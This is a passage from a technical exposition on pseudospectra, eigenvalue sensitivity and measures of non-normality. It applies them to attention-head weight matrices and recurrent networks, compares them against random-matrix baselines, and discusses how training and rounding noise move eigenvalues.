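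The **Grcar matrix** is a test matrix with −1 just below the diagonal, and 1 on the diagonal and the three diagonals above it. As n grows, its eigenvalues collect along curves in the complex plane that cross the real axis near 1.62, whereas the eigenvalues of J are all equal.

The number 2 is about 0.38 from those curves, but it is very nearly an eigenvalue. Let v be the vector whose j-th entry is 0.848ʲ − (−0.661)ʲ, where both constants are rounded here. Multiplying v by the n × n Grcar matrix exactly doubles every entry except the last three, which have errors of the order of 0.848ⁿ because the edge of the matrix cuts off the pattern in those rows. For n = 100, the error is about 10⁻⁷ of the length of v, so a perturbation of norm 10⁻⁷ is enough to make 2 an eigenvalue. This perturbation shrinks by a factor of ten for every 14 extra rows, and for n = 400 it is below 10⁻²⁸.

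*Pseudospectra of Toeplitz Matrices and Operators* describes the same exponential growth of the resolvent throughout a fixed region of the plane. As n increases, the pseudospectra approach a limiting shape. For a large Grcar matrix, the outline of the region is therefore reliable, but the computed eigenvalues inside it depend on rounding.

### Computing the region

The obvious method is to lay a grid over part of the complex plane, compute s_min(zI − A) at each grid point z, and draw contours. Each point requires a singular value decomposition, which takes on the order of n³ operations. The method took Trefethen about four hours on a 1990s workstation for a 200-by-200 matrix and 10,000 grid points.

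A faster method computes the Schur form A = QTQ∗ once, where T = Λ + N is upper triangular. Since zI − A = Q(zI − T)Q∗ and Q preserves lengths, zI − T has the same singular values as zI − A at every z. Solving a triangular linear system takes only about n² operations.

Inverse iteration then finds the least singular value. It starts with a random vector, solves a system with (zI − T)∗, solves another with zI − T, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction that zI − T stretches least, and the factor by which each round lengthens it approaches 1/s_min². Trefethen used the related Lanczos iteration, which converged in about three rounds at most grid points and reduced the four hours to 29 minutes. Skipping the empty parts of the plane and discarding irrelevant eigenvalues cut the time to under four minutes. The full computation takes on the order of n³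 operations once, plus n² for each grid point. Li used this method for roughly 350,000 matrix analyses of attention patterns from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

A grid can miss the most reliable eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is well conditioned and far from the others, its piece of the region is a disc of radius about ε. A 100-by-100 grid over a square of side 4 has points about 0.04 apart, so for ε = 0.001 the chance that a grid point falls inside the disc is only about 0.2%. If none does, the plot shows no contour around that eigenvalue, and any number computed from the grid, such as the largest |z| in the region, may be too small. Li corrects the largest |z| by using ρ + ε as a lower bound, which holds because the ε-pseudospectrum always contains a disc of radius ε around each eigenvalue. A finer local grid around each eigenvalue, a few times εκ(λ) wide, corrects the plot as well. Tracing the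 boundary from a starting point avoids the grid, but it can miss holes and separate pieces.

For matrices too large to compute a Schur form, Wright and Trefethen (2001) showed in *Large-Scale Computation of Pseudospectra Using ARPACK and Eigs* that a standard iterative eigenvalue solver can estimate the pseudospectra with little extra computation. Kostić, Cvetković and Cvetković (2026), in *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems*, approximated a large matrix using only its leading singular directions. If σ is the largest discarded singular value, the ε-pseudospectrum of the original matrix contains the approximation's (ε − σ)-pseudospectrum and lies inside the approximation's (ε + σ)-pseudospectrum. The inner bound exists only if ε exceeds σ, so the method works well for matrices whose singular values decrease quickly.

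### The trap in low-rank weight products

An attention head's OV and QK matrices are large but have low rank. In Llama 3.1 8B, each is a 4096-by-4096 matrix UV∗, where U and V have 128 columns each, so its rank is at most 128. Its nonzero eigenvalues can be found from the 128-by-128 core V∗U. If UV∗x = λx with λ ≠ 0, multiplying by V∗ gives (V∗U)(V∗x) = λ(V∗x), so λ is also an eigenvalue of V∗U.

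Computing the pseudospectrum from the core gives the wrong answer. For example, let U = e₁ and V = e₂, the first two coordinate vectors. The product e₁e₂∗ has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, so it is a two-by-two Jordan block surrounded by zeros. Its ε-pseudospectrum is a disc of radius √(ε + ε²), which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.0001. The core is the single number e₂∗e₁ = 0, and its pseudospectrum for the same ε is a disc of radius 0.0001, about a hundred times too narrow.

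The core's pseudospectra can also be misleading in the other direction. For any invertible k-by-k matrix S, replacing U by US and V∗ by S⁻¹V∗ leaves the product UV∗ unchanged but turns the core into S⁻¹(V∗U)S. The core keeps the same eigenvalues, but its eigenvectors can become arbitrarily close to parallel. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have cores with very different pseudospectra.

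The correct reduction keeps twice as many dimensions. The columns of U and V span a space of at most 2k dimensions. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, and let M = P∗UV∗P. The full matrix UV∗ acts as M on this space and maps everything perpendicular to it to zero. The ε-pseudospectrum of UV∗ is therefore the union of M's ε-pseudospectrum and a disc of radius ε around 0. For a head in Llama 3.1 8B, M is at most 256-by-256, so each grid point takes about 256 times fewer operations than with the full matrix. The nonzero eigenvalues also have the same condition numbers in M as in UV∗. Kostić and colleagues give an equivalent formula that obtains s_min(zI − UV∗) from a 2k-by-2k eigenvalue problem.

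### Allowing only the perturbations a network can undergo

The ordinary pseudospectrum allows every complex perturbation E of norm below ε, but training and rounding produce a much narrower range of changes. A structured pseudospectrum contains only the eigenvalues of A + E for those perturbations E that are of a chosen kind. It is therefore always a subset of the ordinary one, and how much smaller it is depends on the kind chosen.

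A network's weights are real, but the smallest perturbation E that makes a non-real z an eigenvalue is generally complex. For the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1), the ordinary pseudospectrum at ε = 0.00001 includes non-real numbers, but no real perturbation of that size can produce a non-real eigenvalue. The complex conjugate would also have to be an eigenvalue in the same piece of the region, and each piece contains only one eigenvalue. The conclusion that this matrix produces no oscillation therefore holds under real perturbations up to ε = 0.000025. Above that size, restricting E to real matrices helps much less, because real changes to the lower-left entry can make the eigenvalues non-real.

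**Low-rank perturbations.** Requiring E to have low rank does not shrink the region that eigenvalues can reach, because a rank-one E can move an eigenvalue to any point of the ordinary pseudospectrum. Fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights can therefore move an eigenvalue as far as any other change of the same norm. Requiring A + E to keep the low rank of A does limit where the eigenvalues can move. Every attention head meets this requirement, because training changes the factors U and V instead of their product.

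For this purpose the core is useful after all. If U changes by F and V by G, the core changes by at most

‖V‖‖F‖ + ‖U‖‖G‖ + ‖F‖‖G‖,

and the new nonzero eigenvalues lie in the core's pseudospectrum for any ε above this number. In the example with e₁ and e₂, changes of norm 0.0001 to both factors can move the eigenvalue by only about 0.0002. The ordinary pseudospectrum of the product for a perturbation of that size has a radius of 0.014. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary region would reject an eigenvalue that retraining the factors could hardly move.

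**Entrywise rounding.** Rounding changes each weight by at most some small fraction η of its own size, so a weight of exactly zero remains zero. To first order, it moves a simple eigenvalue by at most

η · |y|ᵀ|A||x| / |y∗x|,

where the bars around A, x and y in the numerator mean that every entry is replaced by its absolute value. For the eigenvalue 1 of the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1), this bound is just η, although κ(λ) is about 1000. The zero in the lower-left corner is responsible, since a perturbation there did all the damage before. Weight matrices in a trained transformer rarely have exact zeros in such convenient places. In Basak's experiment, a random rotation filled in the zeros of the Jordan block, and rounding then moved its eigenvalues almost to the unit circle.

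Structured pseudospectra are harder to compute, because no formula in terms of s_min(zI − A) is available for most structures. *Spectra and pseudospectra in the evaluation of material stability* (2024) plots the eigenvalues of 400 perturbed matrices that have the required structure. Such a sample can miss the worst cases and make the region look too small. Noschese and Reichel (2016), in *Approximated structured pseudospectra*, instead start from the rank-one perturbation yx∗ that moves an eigenvalue fastest and project it onto the allowed structure. In their examples, this approximated the region much better than random perturbations did, with less computation.

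Researchers disagree about whether to use the structured region. Trefethen recommends plotting ordinary pseudospectra whenever one plots the eigenvalues of a nonsymmetric matrix, but says that the study of structured perturbations "lacks a good justification". Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, likewise report that using the distance to a bad matrix as a measure of robustness is somewhat controversial, especially for structured perturbations.

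The causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so each of Li's attention patterns is a lower triangular matrix whose eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. A change that respects the mask can move an eigenvalue by no more than the change in one diagonal entry. By the structured test, these eigenvalues are therefore as reliable as those of a normal matrix, and it is correct to claim that they will survive a small change to the weights. But for a previous-token head they are mostly close to 0, which suggests that the head passes on almost nothing, although it moves each token's information one place along. The ring near the unit circle in the ordinary pseudospectrum is a sign of this problem, because a large resolvent far from the eigenvalues also limits how well they can describe the matrix's action over a few steps (the Kreiss constant measures this).

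## Measuring departure from normality, and the random-matrix baseline

Pseudospectra are regions of the plane, so they are awkward to compare across hundreds of attention heads or layers. Papers therefore often report a single number for how far a matrix is from normal. At least four such measures are in use, and *Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks* (2019) notes that no unique scalar quantifies non-normality. Different measures can lead to completely different conclusions about the same matrix.

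### Four measures

**Henrici departure** is the Frobenius norm of N, the part of the Schur form above the diagonal, divided by the Frobenius norm of A. Since the squared entries of A add up to the squared eigenvalues plus the squared entries of N,

departure = √(1 − (|λ₁|² + … + |λₙ|²) / ‖A‖_F²).

Departure from normality measures how much of the matrix's Frobenius norm the eigenvalues don't account for. Computing it requires all the eigenvalues but no eigenvectors. For an attention head's product UV∗, where U and V each have k columns, k-by-k matrices are enough, because the nonzero eigenvalues are those of V∗U and ‖UV∗‖_F² is the trace of (U∗U)(V∗V).

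**The commutator score** is ‖AA∗ − A∗A‖ divided by ‖A‖². Each diagonal entry of AA∗ − A∗A is the squared length of a row minus that of the corresponding column. In a recurrent network, that entry compares the weights coming into a unit with the weights going out. Computing the score takes two matrix multiplications and doesn't require eigenvalues.

**The norm ratio** ‖A‖/ρ is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, divided by the most it stretches an eigenvector. Iterative methods usually find both numbers from repeated matrix–vector products, each of which takes about n² operations. *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) shows that the ratio never exceeds κ(V), so a large ratio guarantees a large κ(V).

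**κ(V)** bounds the sensitivity of every eigenvalue at once. It requires the most computation of the four, because it needs all the eigenvectors and then the singular values of V. In double precision, a computed value near 10¹⁶ means only that the true value is too large to determine.

Scaling the eigenvectors to length 1 does not always determine κ(V). *From Wavefunction Regularity to Eigenvector Conditioning* (2026) gives the example of the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Its eigenvalue 1 has a plane of eigenvectors, and any two different directions in that plane can serve as columns of V. κ(V) is 2.41 if they are perpendicular and grows without limit as they approach each other. An OV matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has the eigenvalue 0 at least 3,968 times, so its κ(V) depends on which eigenvectors the software returns for that eigenvalue. Choosing perpendicular ones keeps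 this choice from inflating κ(V).

### Where the measures disagree

In this table, the commutator score uses Frobenius norms.

| Matrix | Henrici departure | Commutator score | ‖A‖/ρ | κ(V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 0.001), (0, 1) | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 | 1.0005 | infinite |
| Rows (1, 2), (0, −1) | 0.82 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rows (1, 100), (0, 1.1) | 0.9999 | 1.41 | 91 | 2000 |
| Rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | infinite |
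| Jordan block, n = 1000 | 1 | 0.0014 | infinite | infinite |

The first matrix is almost normal by three of the measures, but it is defective, so its eigenvalue has an infinite condition number. Adding 10⁻⁹ in the lower-left corner moves the eigenvalues by 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the perturbation. The second matrix has a large departure, but its eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are far apart and their condition numbers are only √2. Replacing the 2 with 10 raises the departure to 0.99, but the condition numbers are still only about 5.

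The norm ratio does not detect the non-normality of the fourth matrix, because the well-conditioned eigenvalue 1 determines both the norm and the spectral radius. For the Jordan block, the departure is 1 because all the eigenvalues are 0, but the commutator score is small because only the first and last rows differ in length from the corresponding columns.

A departure score leaves out the distance between the eigenvalues. Changing the lower-right entry of the third matrix from 1.1 to 51 lowers κ(λ) from 1000 to 2.2, as calculated earlier, but lowers the departure only to 0.89. Elsner and Paardekooper (1984), in *On measures of nonnormality of matrices*, compare nine measures and include a bound by R. A. Smith that shows the role of the gaps. If dⱼ is the distance from λⱼ to the nearest other eigenvalue, then for the best choice of V, κ(V) is at most the sum over all j of

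(1 + ‖N‖_F² / ((n − 1)dⱼ²))^((n−1)/2).

The bound depends on N only through the ratio of ‖N‖_F to the gaps. It is tight enough to be useful for small matrices, but not for large ones. For example, if n is 100 and ‖N‖_F is ten times every gap, each term is about 10¹⁵.

Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes (2022), in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*, kept ‖N‖_F at 75 in 200-by-200 matrices and varied only how widely the eigenvalues were spread. This changed the gaps between the eigenvalues and the angles between the eigenvectors. The network amplified almost half of 200 perpendicular starting states when the spread was narrowest, but only two when it was widest.

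There are still guarantees in both directions, though they are weak. Since A = VΛV⁻¹, ‖A‖_F is at most κ(V) times the Frobenius norm of Λ, which rearranges to

κ(V) ≥ 1/√(1 − departure²).

A departure of 0.9 therefore implies a κ(V) of at least 2.3, and a departure of 0.99 implies at least 7. Neither value is large enough to be a concern. In some families of matrices, however, the two measures rise together, and *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) derives the relation for matrices that are non-normal in essentially one direction.

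In the other direction, A is a normal matrix plus QNQ∗, so every eigenvalue of A + E lies within ‖N‖ + ‖E‖ of an eigenvalue of A. For the first matrix in the table, no perturbation can move an eigenvalue by more than 0.001 plus the perturbation's norm, so the infinite condition number does not undermine a claim that needs only two decimal places.

For a large matrix, the same guarantee can be useless, because a small fraction of ‖A‖ may exceed all the gaps that matter. Trefethen computed the scores for a 200-by-200 approximation to an operator from quantum mechanics. The commutator score, in the operator norm, was 0.018 and the departure was 0.022, but κ(V) was 2.8 × 10¹². The non-normality was concentrated in a small part of the operator's domain, so it barely affected scores that average over the whole matrix. The condition numbers of the individual eigenvalues ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 ×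 10¹¹.

A high departure score alone therefore can't show that a particular eigenvalue is unreliable, and a low one can't show that it is reliable.

### What a random matrix scores

A Ginibre matrix has independent Gaussian entries and no learned structure, but it is far from normal. Let G be an n-by-n Ginibre matrix whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/n. Its n² entries have an average square of 1/n, so ‖G‖_F² is about n. As n grows, the eigenvalues of G spread evenly over the disc of radius 1. *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2021) states this result, called the circular law, for both real and complex Ginibre matrices.

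The average of |λ|² over that disc is the integral of r² · 2r from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to about n/2, and

departure = √(1 − (n/2)/n) = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707.

The norm ratio also has a random-matrix baseline, which is about 2. The singular values of G follow the quarter-circle law, described in *Around the circular law* (2011), and the largest is close to 2, while ρ is close to 1. Both baselines hardly change with n once n is large, but the typical κ(λ) of a Ginibre matrix grows like √n. Random matrices of sizes 100 and 10,000 therefore have nearly the same departure from normality, but the larger one's eigenvalues are typically ten times as sensitive.

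Most eigenvalues of a random matrix are also complex. *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix are Real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1993) proves that a real n-by-n Ginibre matrix has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 10 the exact average is 2.93. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same asymptotic count for matrices whose entries are 1 or −1 at random, so the result does not require Gaussian entries.

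For n = 4096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives about 51 real eigenvalues. The variance quoted in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016), (2 − √2)√(2n/π), gives a standard deviation of about 5.5. Roughly 98.7% of a random matrix's eigenvalues are therefore expected to be complex. Fernando and Guitchounts found about 98% in transformer layers, so the percentage alone is no evidence that training produced rotations in the layers. The skip connection does not affect this comparison, because it adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian, which shifts every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the number of real ones unchanged.

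Without a baseline, non-normality that was present before training can be mistaken for an effect of training. Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, trained several kinds of recurrent network and concluded that training often produces non-normal weight matrices. Their score divides the norm of the commutator by ‖W²‖ instead of ‖W‖², so it can be well above 1. The scores they reported ranged from 0.8 to 6. A large Ginibre matrix scores about 1.4 in the Frobenius norm and 1.3 in the operator norm. The matrices that scored 0.8 and 0.9 were therefore closer to normal than a random matrix, and one that scored 1.6 was hardly different from it. Only the scores of 4 to 6 clearly need an explanation other than randomness.

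### Choosing a matched null

For a matrix whose structure was fixed before training, the right baseline is a matched null that keeps that structure and randomizes the rest, not the Ginibre value.

Low rank matters most for attention heads. Take two random factors U and V, each with d rows and k columns of independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, where k is much smaller than d. Then ‖UV∗‖_F² is about d²k. The core V∗U behaves like a k-by-k Ginibre matrix with entries of variance d, so its squared eigenvalues add up to about k²d/2. The departure of the product is therefore about

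√(1 − k/(2d)).

A random head with the dimensions of a GPT-2 head (k = 64, d = 768) has a departure from normality of 0.98. A trained head with a departure of 0.95 is therefore closer to normal than a random head, although it would look extremely non-normal compared with 0.707, the value for a large random matrix with independent Gaussian entries.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* uses a stricter null for QK matrices. It keeps each head's singular values and randomizes the directions of its singular vectors, so any difference from the null comes from how the head's input and output directions line up. Of GPT-2's 144 heads, 141 differed from this null by more than two standard deviations on at least one of two measures of asymmetry. One measure is the size of the antisymmetric part (M − Mᵀ)/2 relative to M. Its random value also happens to be 0.707, but it is not the Henrici departure, since the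 quarter-turn is entirely antisymmetric and has departure 0.

A skip connection changes the baseline in the opposite direction. Adding the identity to the Ginibre matrix G leaves N, the eigenvectors and all the condition numbers unchanged, but it doubles ‖G‖_F², so the departure falls from 0.707 to 0.5. A lower score after such an addition says nothing about whether the eigenvalues became more reliable. (In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts measured a fall from 0.91 to 0.47 with depth as the identity came to dominate.)

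Sometimes the fixed structure determines the score completely. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) reports a departure of 1.00 for a network of papers connected to a 1967 article by Stanley Milgram. Papers cite earlier papers, so listing them by date makes the matrix triangular with zeros on its diagonal. Every eigenvalue is therefore 0, and shuffling the citations so that each paper still cites only earlier ones would give 1.00 again.

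### The objection about coordinates

For any invertible S, the matrix SAS⁻¹ represents the same linear map as A in different coordinates. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the departure from normality, the norm ratio and κ(V) can all change unless S preserves perpendicularity. One could therefore object that these measures describe the choice of coordinates rather than the network.

We can rescale the earlier matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1) by measuring the second coordinate in units a hundred times smaller. The entry 100 becomes 1, the departure falls from 0.9999 to 0.56, and κ(λ) falls from about 1000 to about 10. But the same change of units multiplies the lower-left entry by 100, so the perturbation of 0.0001 there becomes 0.01, and its effect on the eigenvalues is unchanged.

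| | Original units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-right entry | 100 | 1 |
| κ(λ) | about 1000 | about 10 |
| Perturbation in the lower-left corner | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| First-order shift | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Perturbed eigenvalues | 0.938 and 1.162 | 0.938 and 1.162 |

The choice of units determines which perturbations count as small, but it doesn't affect how far a given change to the network moves the eigenvalues. We therefore need a norm that describes the noise. In physical problems, Trefethen chooses S so that the ordinary length of a vector matches a physically meaningful quantity before computing the pseudospectra.

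In a trained network, the choice of norm and coordinates depends largely on the source of the noise. If training noise is about equally large in every stored weight, the operator norm in the stored coordinates is a reasonable choice. Rotating the residual stream does not affect any of the measures, because rotations preserve lengths, but rescaling its individual coordinates does. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* multiplies the gains of the normalization layer into the QK factors before analyzing them, and a departure from normality computed without that step would be that of a different matrix.

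In some networks, the scale of each hidden unit is arbitrary. A recurrent network that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, computes the same outputs if one unit's activation is scaled up by 100 and the weights into and out of that unit are adjusted to match. This changes the recurrent matrix W to SWS⁻¹, with S diagonal, so two networks with identical behavior can have very different departures from normality. The rescaling does not change the entrywise bound given earlier for rounding to a fixed number of significant digits. But noise of a fixed size in every weight does not scale with the weights, so it could barely move an eigenvalue in one of the two networks and shift it far in the other.

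## Worst-case perturbations and training noise

Condition numbers and pseudospectra describe the effect of the worst perturbation of a given size. For a single eigenvalue λ, that perturbation is the rank-one matrix yx∗, built from λ's left and right eigenvectors. We have no obvious reason to expect rounding errors or the random part of training to align with this matrix. One can therefore object that pseudospectra show eigenvalue shifts that trained networks hardly ever undergo. Basak makes a similar point about physical and biological systems, where no adversary chooses the noise.

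### The typical shift

Suppose the entries of E are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. The first-order shift of λ is y∗Ex / y∗x, and its numerator is a sum of n² independent terms, one for each entry of E. The mean square of this sum is

(σ²/n) · (|y₁|² + … + |yₙ|²) · (|x₁|² + … + |xₙ|²) = σ²‖x‖²‖y‖²/n,

so the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

κ(λ)σ/√n.

For large n, the operator norm of E is about 2σ. A perturbation of that norm in the worst direction would shift λ by about 2σκ(λ), which is 2√n times as far as E typically shifts it. For a matrix of width 4096, the factor is 128. Independent noise has a smaller effect because it is spread evenly over n² directions in the space of matrices, and only its component along yx∗ shifts λ to first order.

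If a recurrent network has 256 units, its slowest mode has eigenvalue 0.999 and κ(λ) = 10, and σ is 0.001, then the worst-case perturbation moves that eigenvalue by 0.02. This would cut the memory from 1,000 tokens to about 47 or turn the decay into growth. The typical shift is only 0.0006, which leaves a memory of between 600 and 2,700 tokens. A researcher who used the worst case would discard an estimate of the memory that is correct to within a factor of three.

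### Random matrices have sensitive eigenvalues

The division by √n helps only if κ(λ) does not itself grow with n. In a Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1/n, it does. Chalker and Mehlig, in *Eigenvector statistics in non-Hermitian random matrix ensembles*, calculated that an eigenvalue at λ inside the unit disc has an average κ(λ)² of

n(1 − |λ|²).

They point out that the left and right eigenvectors behave like independent random vectors. Two independent random unit vectors in n dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√n in magnitude, so κ(λ), which is the reciprocal of that magnitude, is about √n.

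Putting this average into the formula for the typical shift gives σ√(1 − |λ|²). Near the middle of the disc the shift is about σ, however large the matrix is, whereas for a normal matrix it would be σ/√n. Chalker and Mehlig tested this difference by gradually changing the proportions in a mixture of two independent random matrices. As the proportions changed, the mean square speed of the eigenvalues was about n times as large for Ginibre matrices as for Hermitian ones. *Statistical properties of eigenvectors in non-Hermitian Gaussian random matrix ensembles* explains this result by showing that the mean square speed equals the average of κ(λ)² divided by n.

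The first-order formula assumes a small perturbation, but the conclusion also holds for noise that builds up over time. In *The distribution of overlaps between eigenvectors of Ginibre matrices*, Bourgade and Dubach (2018) let every entry of a complex Ginibre matrix drift randomly. Once the accumulated noise reaches variance σ²/n per entry, an eigenvalue that started at λ has a mean square displacement of about σ²(1 − |λ|²).

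Neighboring eigenvalues of a 4096-by-4096 Ginibre matrix are about 0.03 apart. Noise equal to 3% of the typical entry moves an eigenvalue in the middle of the disc about that far, so the new eigenvalues there can no longer be matched to the old ones. The disc as a whole hardly changes, because the noise only turns one random matrix into another. Claims about the overall shape of such a spectrum therefore still hold, even though claims about individual eigenvalues inside it do not.

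Averages also don't show how much the condition numbers vary. Bourgade and Dubach derived the full distribution of κ(λ) for complex Ginibre matrices. Osman (2024), in *Universality for Diagonal Eigenvector Overlaps of non-Hermitian Random Matrices*, proved that the same distribution applies when the independent entries are not Gaussian. Osman also proved the corresponding result for the real eigenvalues of real matrices, where very large condition numbers are much more common. The table gives κ(λ) in units of √(n(1 − |λ|²)).

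| | Complex matrix | Real eigenvalue of a real matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Median κ(λ) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Share above 3 | 0.6% | 5% |
| Share above 10 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

For the real eigenvalues, the tail is so heavy that the average of κ(λ)² is infinite. Small values are extremely rare in both cases. In a complex Ginibre matrix, the condition numbers of all eigenvalues away from the edge of the disc very probably lie between roughly n^(1/2) and n^(3/4), or 64 and 512 for n = 4096.

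Weight matrices are real, but most of their eigenvalues are complex. As of 2024, mathematicians knew the average of κ(λ)² for the complex eigenvalues of real random matrices, but not its distribution. Training may also change the size of κ(λ)². Chen, Xiao and Ryu (2026) found in *Universal Eigenvector Statistics of Non-Hermitian Random Matrices* that this size is not universal and has to be measured in each system. Even among Gaussian matrices, imposing a symmetry can halve or double the average. The Ginibre formula is therefore a baseline, and a claim about a trained matrix requires computing κ(λ) for that matrix.

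### Eigenvalues outside the cloud

Researchers usually interpret an outlier, which stands apart from the cloud of eigenvalues, or an eigenvalue near the cloud's edge. These are much better determined than eigenvalues from the middle of the cloud (the bulk), which researchers rarely interpret. Osman's result for the edge implies that κ(λ) grows only like n^(1/4) there, and n^(1/4) is 8 for n = 4096.

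For an outlier, a simple model shows what matters. Add a learned part θuv∗, where u and v have length 1, to a large Ginibre matrix G. If |θv∗u| is greater than 1, one eigenvalue leaves the disc and settles near λ = θv∗u. Its right eigenvector is a multiple of (λI − G)⁻¹u, and its left eigenvector is a multiple of the conjugate transpose of (λI − G)⁻¹ applied to v. Expanding the inverse in powers of G gives

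κ(λ) ≈ |λ|² / ((|λ|² − 1)|v∗u|).

For the outlier, κ(λ) does not depend on the dimension n. If u = v and the outlier is twice as far from zero as the edge of the disc, κ(λ) is 1.3. For n = 4096, the typical shift is then 0.02σ, about 50 times smaller than in the middle of the disc. If the outlier is only 1.1 times as far from zero as the edge, κ(λ) rises to 5.8. The factor |v∗u| measures the non-normality of the learned part. If the directions it reads from and writes to are nearly perpendicular, with v∗u = 0.1, κ(λ) is ten times as large as when u = v for the same λ.

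For eigenvalues like these the objection to worst-case analysis is largely right, as long as the noise really is independent from entry to entry.

### Noise added to a strongly non-normal matrix

The formula for the typical shift does not apply to a defective matrix, because κ(λ) is infinite. In the n-by-n Jordan block from earlier, a number δ in the lower-left corner moves the eigenvalues from zero to a distance δ^(1/n). When n is large, this distance is nearly the same whether δ is a worst-case perturbation or one random entry. For n = 100 and σ = 10⁻⁶, a typical corner entry is 10⁻⁷, which moves the eigenvalues to a distance of 0.85. A perturbation with the same norm as the full random matrix, but concentrated in the corner, would move them to 0.88.

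Random noise in every entry has a similar effect. If the noise entries shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, almost all the eigenvalues of the noisy Jordan block approach the unit circle as n grows. Basak's survey describes the same behavior for banded Toeplitz matrices, which have the same number along each diagonal and nonzero entries only near the main one. If aₖ is the number on the k-th diagonal, the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix gather along the curve traced by the sum of aₖζᵏ as ζ goes once around the unit circle. The eigenvalues without noise may be far from this curve. Basak plots the noisy eigenvalues for n = 1000 with noise of about one millionth in each entry.

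The noise level does not always stop affecting the eigenvalues as n grows. Suppose a large matrix consists of many Jordan blocks, each of size ln n, and the noise has size n^(−γ). The distance of the eigenvalues from zero is then about (n^(−γ))^(1/ln n) = e^(−γ), which depends on γ even in the limit. A mechanism inferred from these eigenvalues would therefore reflect the noise level.

Random noise can also conceal part of the pseudospectrum. Plotting the eigenvalues of several randomly perturbed copies of a matrix is a popular substitute for computing pseudospectra, because it takes much less work. Ahmadian, Fumarola and Miller (2013), in *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity*, worked out where the eigenvalues of M + σJ lie when J has independent entries of variance 1/n. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the singular values of zI − M. Apart from a few stragglers,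 the eigenvalues fill the region where

(1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ²)/n ≥ 1/σ².

A point z belongs to the pseudospectrum if even one singular value of zI − A is small enough, where A is the unperturbed matrix. Random noise brings many eigenvalues to z only if the average of 1/s² over the singular values s is large even after leaving out a handful of tiny ones.

In the Jordan block, the point z = 0 gives n − 1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0. Without the zero, the average is 1, which is below 1/σ² whenever σ is less than 1. The noise therefore moves nearly all the eigenvalues away from 0, where all the exact eigenvalues were. For σ = 0.5, they fill a ring with radii between 0.87 and 1.12, and only a few remain in the hole. The pseudospectrum for perturbations of the same norm is a full disc that includes the hole. An experiment with random noise correctly shows the effect of that kind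 of noise, but an empty region in the plot is not evidence that small perturbations cannot put an eigenvalue there.

### Noise that improves the eigenvectors

Noise changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and it tends to improve the conditioning of badly conditioned eigenvectors. Banks and colleagues call this Gaussian regularization. They use it to prove their earlier bound, which says that some change E of norm at most δ‖A‖ brings κ(V) down to 4n^(3/2)(1 + 1/δ) or less. The proof finds E by adding complex Gaussian noise.

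Let A be scaled to have norm at most 1, and let G be an n × n complex Ginibre matrix. The smallest singular value of G is below ε with probability at most n²ε². Subtracting G from a fixed matrix instead of from zero makes small singular values less likely. A point z therefore lies in the ε-pseudospectrum of A + δG with probability at most n²ε²/δ², so the expected area of the pseudospectrum within a region of area S is at most n²ε²S/δ².

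For very small ε, the pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius εκ(λ), whose total area is πε² times the sum of the κ(λ)². Comparing the two areas shows that the expected sum of κ(λ)² over the eigenvalues in the region is at most

n²S/(πδ²).

If we apply this to a disc containing all the eigenvalues and use the earlier bound on κ(V) in terms of the κ(λ), we get the factor n^(3/2)/δ. Banks and colleagues also show that no choice of E can make the dependence on δ better than 1/δ^(1−1/n).

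This proof uses complex noise, which does not occur in a network with real weights. Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020), in *On the Real Davies' Conjecture*, proved a similar result for real matrices and real noise that need not be Gaussian. Their bound is a constant times n²√(ln(n/δ))/δ. Erdős and Ji (2023), in *Wegner estimate and upper bound on the eigenvalue condition number*, added independent noise of order 1 to an arbitrary fixed matrix of bounded norm. With complex noise, the expected κ(λ)² in the bulk is then at most about n, up to logarithmic factors, as in a Ginibre matrix. They connect this to why many numerical algorithms work well despite very bad worst cases, which is that inputs in practice already contain some noise.

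If training had added independent noise of size δ to a matrix of norm 1, its eigenvalues would typically have a κ(λ) of at most about √n/δ. Later noise of size σ would then move them by about κ(λ)σ/√n, which is at most about σ/δ. Suppose training noise is 1% of the norm and rounding error is 0.001%. Rounding then typically moves an eigenvalue by no more than 0.1% of the norm, even if the matrix would have been defective without the training noise. The theorem is useful only when the later noise is much smaller than the training noise, because when σ is as large as δ, the bound allows a shift as large as the norm of the whole matrix.

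Recomputing eigenvalues from the saved weights in higher precision gives the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix A + E, which can be far from those of A. If noise has moved the eigenvalues of a Jordan block onto a ring, the recomputed values may nearly match the first computed values, but different noise would have put the eigenvalues at different positions on the ring.

### HiPPO and the choice of eigenvalues

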